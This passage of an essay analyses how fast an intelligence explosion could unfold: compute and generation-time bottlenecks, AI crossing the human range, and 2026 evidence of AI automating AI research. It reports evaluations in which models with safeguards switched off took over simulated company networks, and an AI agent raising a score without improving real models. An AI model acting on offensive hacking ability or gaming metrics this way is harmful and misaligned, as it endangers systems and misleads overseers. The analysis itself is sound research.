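The ceiling might be very high, though. The table below assumes that a company starts by spending equal amounts on researchers and on computing power for experiments, then gets more labour but no more computing power. It uses the same type of model as Whitfill and Wu and does not adjust for duplicated effort.

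| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 16 times | about 300 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |

The row for 0.89 comes from a check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, which lowered their first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold, so a lasting software explosion would be very unlikely, but a thousandfold increase in labour would still raise research effort 16-fold. The estimate stayed above 1 in other checks. It was 2.3 for DeepMind alone, which has the best pay data, and about 1.5 for the years since 2020.

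These checks can't fix the weaknesses in the data. The staff figures don't separate researchers from people in sales or operations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which research used nine times as much computing power as training, although the two estimates may count different things. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

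In later work, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a figure of 49% for a self-sustaining acceleration, but its model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. The figure therefore doesn't account for a shortage of computing power for experiments or training.

### Smaller and better experiments

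The main reply to the worry about computing power is that better researchers would waste less of it. They would drop bad ideas before testing them, design experiments to answer several questions at once, and learn more from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the result at full size, a company could run 1,000 small tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test.

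Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second model, but find that a fixed advantage doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. Similarly, with 1,000 times as many cars, the taxi firm could carry far more passengers, but it would eventually run out of cars again. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, as Chan and colleagues point out, and AI might find ways to improve those predictions. But some of the most valuable ideas look unimpressive at small scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains only when there is a lot of computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, that is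 about an eightfold gain for small models and a nearly hundredfold gain for the largest, so a researcher who looked only at small models would have missed most of the progress.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, but the benefit is limited. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can reproduce last year's best model with a tenth of the computing power and run ten times as many experiments at that level. But it will probably use the whole saving to make its next model more capable, so a full-size test of an idea for that model will take as much computing power as before.

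Some research doesn't require many large experiments. For example, it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. AI could probably find many improvements like this without much extra computing power, but such improvements are also limited. Chan and colleagues say that some advances might come from theory alone, or from new approaches that rely less on computing power.

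A shortage of computing power is therefore a better argument against progress that keeps accelerating than against a single large burst. For the shortage to prevent even the burst, the elasticity would have to be well below 1, and the only estimates that low depend on the weakest data.

### Why the loop needs time

More chips wouldn't remove every delay, because some steps can't start until others finish. In an article for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion also need to account for how much researchers can work in parallel. Ord studies the generation time, the total delay in the loop, and shows that it changes what kind of explosion is possible.

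Most models of an explosion use continuous equations, in which every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Suppose the rate of improvement equals the square of current capability. Capability starts at 1, and at its initial rate it would double in three months. Because the rate rises with capability, the first doubling takes only six weeks, the second takes three weeks, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to three months, so capability passes every finite level before the three months are over.

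The same rule can also be applied in steps, where each AI system takes three months to build and can't help with research until it is finished. Capability then goes from 1 to 2 in the first three months, by which time the continuous version has reached infinity. The stepwise version goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after 15 months, about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite.

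However large each gain is, the total by any given date is finite, because the loop has run a limited number of times and each run has added a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum.

For the curve to become vertical, the time each generation takes must shrink towards zero, quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation is enough. If later generations instead take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. If the times do shrink quickly enough, the gains needn't grow, because adding the same amount with each generation would still add up to infinity within a finite period.

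Ord illustrates this with a model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which works like the speed explosion that Chalmers discusses, with each doubling of computer speed taking half as long as the last:

*2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years*

Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first five cycles don't change, since even the fifth takes a month and a half. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it and every later cycle take a month each.

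| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Months taken, no minimum | Months taken, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 18 | 262,144 times | just under 48 | 59.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

With the minimum, computers are 64 times as fast at the end of year four as at the start, and about 262,000 times as fast a year later. The percentage growth rate has stopped rising, but speed still doubles every month. Ord's result rules out a vertical curve but allows very fast growth. He notes that even if progress sped up tenfold and then accelerated no further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

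The length of the shortest cycle matters much more in practice than whether the equation has a singularity. With a six-month minimum, Solomonoff's computers would be 64 times as fast after five years, instead of 262,000 times.

Delays also slow the takeoff in forecasts where growth never approaches infinity. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software doubles nine times in about 17 months because each improvement immediately makes the AI researchers better. If the researchers improved only when a new model finished training, every three months, the same returns to research would give nine doublings in about 27 months. The takeoff would still be fast, but society would have about ten more months to react.

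Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. He sketches an explosion in which progress speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles into much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches the limits of what is possible.

### Days, months or years

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in three feedback loops. AI could improve the software behind AI, the technology of chips, or the number of chips that factories make. These are Forethought's very rough estimates:

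| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | updating factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | building new factories (years) | 80% | 5 factors of ten, using energy on Earth |

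The chances apply once AI has automated all the work in the loop, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops are most likely to keep accelerating. Robots that can build chip factories and more robots would roughly double their output whenever their number doubled, even without a steady supply of new ideas.

A takeoff within days would have to come mostly from improvements that don't need a new training run, such as fine-tuning an existing model or giving it better tools. Companies could build and test some of these in a day. This is partly why Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling about once a day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years.

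Software improvements probably couldn't sustain that pace for long. Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates that selected improvements of this kind increase effective compute 5- to 30-fold. A 30-fold gain is about five doublings, so at one doubling a day it would last less than a week unless AI kept finding more improvements. Forethought accepts that these gains would eventually run low and that training time would then limit the speed of progress. Ord similarly expects that an agent that kept redesigning its own tools, without changing the underlying model, would soon run out of improvements.

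Training could become much faster, but a company that shortens its training runs gives up some of the capability it could have gained. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in nine days instead of 90, or spend the full 90 days on a much better one. It could also choose a run of about four weeks, with roughly three times as much effective compute as before. Going from human-level AI to superintelligence within days would probably require a way of learning that avoids long training runs.

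A takeoff lasting months to a couple of years is easier to reconcile with these delays. With three-month training runs, a company can train four generations a year, so the pace depends on how much each one improves on the last. On Forethought's figures, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, that is three years of progress, or about six if it must all come from software. Making one such jump a year from software alone would therefore require software to improve about six times as fast as it has recently, and making one in every training run would require about 24 times the recent rate.

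One large jump a year is well within Davidson and Houlden's range for the first speed-up from full automation, and one every three months is near the top of it. Nobody knows how many such jumps separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If one or two are enough, software improvements alone could produce superintelligence in a year or two, as long as experiments don't slow progress.

If software improvements alone aren't enough, the speed of takeoff also depends on hardware. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than AI research, partly because chip specialists pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, so AI companies have little of it to train on. Some new chip designs can go into production almost immediately, but new chip-making machines have to be built and installed first, and new factories take longer still. An explosion that depended on AI improving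 software, chip technology and chip production might begin at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and take years to become dramatic, although Forethought thinks it could eventually double effective compute every few months or faster.

The loops could also speed up at different times. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then stalls, and progress stays fairly slow until better chips and new factories start it accelerating again. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds quicker ways to make chips and build factories before software progress stalls. The delays of 2026 might therefore not last through a takeoff, but AI would first have to become good enough to shorten them.

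Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the later stage in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. A fall from three months to three weeks would be a clear sign that a much faster takeoff had become possible.

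## How long AI takes to pass through the human range

Delays in training and manufacturing affect how fast AI can improve, but the length of a takeoff also depends on how much AI has to improve. Many people who expect a sudden jump think the gap between ordinary and the best human ability is small, as on Yudkowsky's scale, where the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. If they are right, AI would be useful but not yet superhuman for only a very short time.

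The main reason to think the human range is narrow is that people's brains are so alike. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied with the analogy of a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which can do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix a slow one in an afternoon, because it already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. But somebody whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour might be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Differences between people may likewise come largely from harmful mutations in a design that already works, whereas AI developers have to come up with the design.

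This makes the similarity of human brains weak evidence for a narrow range, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. Comparisons between people don't settle the question either. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites work from 1935 in which the best and worst of a thousand people often differed only by a factor of two or three. A takeoff depends instead on how much work it takes to get AI from one level to the other. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, but an engineer couldn't use that to estimate how long it would take to build a running robot.

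### Decades for chess, three years for pictures

A more direct test is how long AI has taken to cross the human range in the past. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studied several tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, about level with the world champion | 38 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier, beginner | 2017, better than the top-ranked player | 30 or more |
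| StarCraft, a video game | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | 20 |
| Spotting diabetic eye damage | 1996, just below expert | 2016, about expert | 20 |
| Labelling pictures | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

These numbers depend heavily on the start and end points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which compare players by their results. A beginner is rated around 800, and the human record is 2882. If the crossing ended in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, it took 40 years instead of 49. If it started at professional level, about 2200, it would have taken about 16 years at the average pace.

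The studies use end points that differ in difficulty. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) ends with the program Chinook drawing six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) ends with a version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends with only a win over a strong professional who wasn't the world's best, and even that result depends on whether the AI is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

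AI can take a long time to cross even a small part of the human range. The first program for spotting diabetic eye damage, in 1996, caught 88% of diseased eyes, while eye doctors averaged 82%. But it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, while the doctors averaged 95%. It took until 2016 for a Google system to do about as well as the doctors on both measures. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes this as about ten years, but the dates are 20 years apart.

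Labelling pictures is the best evidence that the human range is narrow. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what is in each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the bottom of the range at 81%, the median score of five untrained people. AI beat that in 2012 and passed a trained person in 2015. The best of the five untrained people scored 89%, which AI hadn't reached in 2012, so AI took less than three years to get from that person's level past the trained person's. But people don't compete at labelling pictures, and a real champion might have stayed ahead for longer.

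The two best-documented cases also differ in how long AI spent below the human range. Picture-labelling programs spent more than 14 years below it, then crossed it quickly, as Yudkowsky's scale would suggest. Chess programs could match a beginner as soon as they could play a complete game, then spent half a century improving. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) called Grace's evidence very convincing overall. That evidence does refute the claim that AI always crosses the range quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about AI in general, because most of the cases are games and all involve single-task programs.

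AI can cross the human range quickly without a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The crossing was quick because progress had already been fast and trained people performed only slightly better than untrained people.

### Mathematics, unfamiliar games and hacking

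General-purpose AI has recently crossed large parts of the human range much faster. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold a year later. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In a little over two years, AI went from a silver medal to solving problems that no human mathematician had solved.

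An olympiad medallist is already far better than most people, though. Chatbots were still getting school word problems wrong in 2022, so going from ordinary ability to the best took more like four years. The end point is debatable too, because the agents that solved Navier–Stokes were more like a research community than one mathematician, and Claude had a human partner on the Riemann hypothesis. Single models are now very strong as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. But people had already chosen all of these problems, and much of mathematics is finding new questions worth asking.

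The fastest change was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% by November.

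Those scores come from the standard test setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. So depending on the setup, AI either went from almost nothing to a perfect score in eight months or still has some way to go. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparisons with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. But the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies, and the benchmark's makers think truly general AI should be able to manage with it.

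ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With an adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That puts it above a typical player, but the paper doesn't compare it with the best players. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could finish a game. Instead, once a model understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. If understanding a game is nearly all-or-nothing, a small improvement in the model can produce a large jump in its score.

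Hacking took longer. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best models of two years earlier could barely do beginner-level exercises. No model completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. It also became the first model to take over a simulation of a small, weakly defended company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the takeover would take a person 20 hours.

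By December, two models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The models had their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

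On these results, AI went from beginner to expert at hacking in roughly two years, though it may not have reached the top of the human range. In September, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on the hard challenges but solved none in the "Elite" category.

The recent crossings look short partly because of how people choose tests. ARC Prize designed its games to be easy for people and hard for AI, so AI's score was bound to start near zero in 2026, however long researchers had already spent on the underlying abilities. Any list of completed crossings is also biased toward short ones, because it leaves out skills that AI is still struggling with.

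### Width is not speed

Human researchers, money and computing power produced most of the progress in all these cases. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the improvement in chess programs to faster computers and the rest to better algorithms. Recently, AI companies have spent far more each year than anyone ever spent on chess. An AI that passes through the human range in two years with that much money might have taken decades on a chess programmer's budget.

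These cases give some idea of how wide the human range is, but not of whether AI that improves itself would keep accelerating. AI Impacts notes that past crossing times are less informative if future progress comes from self-improvement, because AI might then cross the same range much faster.

The width of the human range still affects how long a takeoff would last. If full automation of AI research made progress ten times as fast, a range that would have taken three years to cross would take less than four months, but one that would have taken 49 years would still take almost five years. A narrow range can make a takeoff quick even if progress speeds up only once. The recent results are therefore good evidence that takeoff will be fast if AI research is fully automated, but not that self-improvement will keep accelerating progress.

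### Where AI still makes simple mistakes

AI still has trouble with some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, most of which take a person about a minute. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

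AI passed a trained person at labelling pictures in 2015, but more than a decade later it is still worse than people at other visual tasks. How long AI takes to cross the human range in vision therefore depends on which tasks count as vision.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, people also did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did the reverse. More time to think barely helped the models with pictures. When one Google model switched from low to high reasoning effort, the share of maths question groups it consistently got right rose from 55% to 98%, but the share for pictures rose only from 67% to 70%.

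The visual gap is smaller than these examples suggest. The best model answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try, while people got 90.8% of the questions they saw. The selection favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and that most people could answer. Models do worse when they have to be right every time. With four tries at each of four versions of a question, the best one got every try right in 92.4% of cases. Nobody gave people the same test, so we don't know whether they would be more reliable.

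Controlling a robot is a clearer weakness. AI Impacts' review of the human range put robots in the "fumbling and slow" part for some tasks and didn't give a date for when they would leave it. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Robots built for particular jobs can do much better at those jobs, but they are far from matching a person who can work in a kitchen, on a building site and in a hospital ward.

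### No single date for human-level AI

AI abilities tend to improve together. GPT-6 Astra was a large advance in mathematics, unfamiliar games and hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work.

But abilities that improve at the same rate can still reach human level years apart. Suppose people score between 50 and 80 on tests of both mathematics and robot control, and AI gains ten points a year on each. If AI starts at 70 in mathematics and 20 in robot control, it matches the best mathematicians after one year. In robot control, it takes three years to match the least skilled people and six to match the most skilled.

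It is therefore hard to say when AI as a whole reaches human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a system may have outstanding general intelligence despite making odd mistakes, and that excellent results on one kind of task don't prove broad ability. The date of human-level AI could vary widely depending on which fields count and how much weight each gets.

The choice of starting point also changes how sudden a takeoff looks. If we start measuring only when AI catches up with people in its weakest field, the remaining step to superintelligence could be very short, because AI may already be far beyond people in most other fields. The same progress could look gradual if we start when AI first overtakes people in an important field.

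The abilities that matter most for self-improvement are the ones AI research needs, such as knowing which ideas are worth testing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

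The test has only 92 pairs, so luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points, and the results can't show whether models are getting worse. Safety proposals may also be harder to judge than ideas for making AI more capable, which a company can test by running an experiment. But the models that solved famous mathematical problems and broke into AISI's hardest network showed no comparable advance on this test, and the AI Futures Project expects this kind of judgement to matter most once AI has automated coding.

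## Is AI research already speeding up?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. But as Narayanan argued in September, more automation doesn't have to mean faster progress. If an AI writes all the code for a project and the engineers spend the time they save checking it, AI does most of the work but the project takes just as long. Even if the engineers finish early, the next model won't arrive sooner if they then have to wait a month for computers to test the result.

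### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detail. According to its paper *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

In September the company released a broader measure that covers research as well as code, and sorts the work by how much of it Claude does. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) gives these figures:

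| Level | What Claude does | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | large chunks of the work, under close human direction | about 90% |
| Claude leads | most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision | 26% |
| Full autonomy | all of the work, without people | none |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so the 90% presumably includes the work that Claude leads. Claude led none of the company's research and development in February and about a quarter of it six months later.

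That is a fast change, but Anthropic was grading itself, and the line between "large chunks" of a task and "most" of it is a matter of judgement. In the June figures, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. A quarter of the work may also account for much less than a quarter of the next model's improvement, if people still make the most important decisions.

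The forecaster Benjamin Todd extended the September trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this as one of several methods that give similar dates. Six months of data is little to base such a forecast on, especially as full autonomy is still at zero.

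OpenAI counts working time instead. 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's data, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research department was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, up from less than one before June. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent makes progress. The median researcher was using about $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the tenth who used it most were each using more than $7,000 worth.

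OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such systems are still unreliable. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), in November OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

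People still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, mostly from outside the company's own research. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

### Does the work go faster?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Staff reported a fourfold gain in a poll this March of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who were using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

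Polls of this kind are weak evidence. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR recommended that the company survey more people, frame the questions differently and offer more detailed answer choices.

People may also report how much faster AI makes their tasks, even though the question that matters is how much more their work is worth to their team. METR asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. Speed can rise much more than value when people take on extra jobs because AI does them quickly. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic treats them as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they didn't save anyone four years.

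A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR ran such trials, but they are getting harder to do. Developers who expect a lot from AI increasingly decline to take part, or don't submit the tasks where they would most want its help, so METR thinks its latest estimate is probably too low. Lower pay may also have put people off, since METR offered $50 an hour, down from $150 in its first study.

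Outside the AI companies, much of the extra code never turns into extra software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (their study is described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the firm didn't have to reverse a larger share of them, so writing more code doesn't have to lower its quality. But the world's software has not grown in proportion to the code changes on GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store their work. GitHub received about a billion changes in all of 2025 and was on course for 14 billion a year by mid-2026.

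Anthropic has seen the same thing on a smaller scale. Once Claude was writing most of the code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. OpenAI likewise warns that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with its counts of code and experiments. AI almost certainly speeds up research work at both companies, but by less than those counts imply.

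### What happens when AI does the research

AI is already better than people at some well-defined parts of AI research. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Real training code has much less room for improvement, so Anthropic doesn't expect such large gains in practice.

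In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored the agents on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Lambert expected this weakness, in which an AI raises a score without improving the models people use by as much.

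Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the person's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

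But the person had chosen badly in all of those moments. In 127 others where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment it is, and with an equal mix of the two, a model that matched both results would win about 42% of the time. The models are clearly getting better at this, but they don't yet choose better than the people they work with.

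Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results didn't surprise Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Together with the near-chance results on choosing between safety proposals, they suggest that research judgement is improving much more slowly than coding.

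Anthropic responds that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, researchers could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to AI. That would be a large gain, but people would then limit the speed of research, as they did in the 100-task project.

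### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving at this kind of work. METR hires people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Understanding AI gives the example of rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours. AI models attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed on short ones and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and around three hours for GPT-5.

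The horizon used to double about every seven months, so it grew a little over threefold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows tenfold a year.

METR is finding it harder to measure horizons because its tasks have become too easy. The new set it introduced in January already had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and by spring METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer.

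The rate of growth is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a reported ten hours might be four hours or 23. ErnestScribbler also notes that the trend could be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. Testing for that would take data that METR hasn't released.

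A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all tasks that take a person that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. For example, a program can pass every test and still be too messy to use. Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google also supports this, because the horizons in that data were much shorter.

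### Are the models improving faster?

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, and Anthropic keeps its own version that includes its unreleased models. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used that version to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, and the table compares them with two earlier accelerations that Epoch AI found.

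| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best model from any company | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's index, models from all companies | October 2025 | 1.4 times |

All four show progress getting faster, but AI can't have caused all of the speedup. In April 2024 AI was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI points out that the change came at about the time companies started building reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and putting more effort into training by trial and error. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

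METR measured the newer acceleration against progress between March 2024 and October 2025, which was already fast by Epoch's estimate. If both estimates are right, Anthropic has recently been improving its models about three and a half times as fast as the industry did before 2024. This comparison is rough because the two indexes differ.

The 1.9 is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

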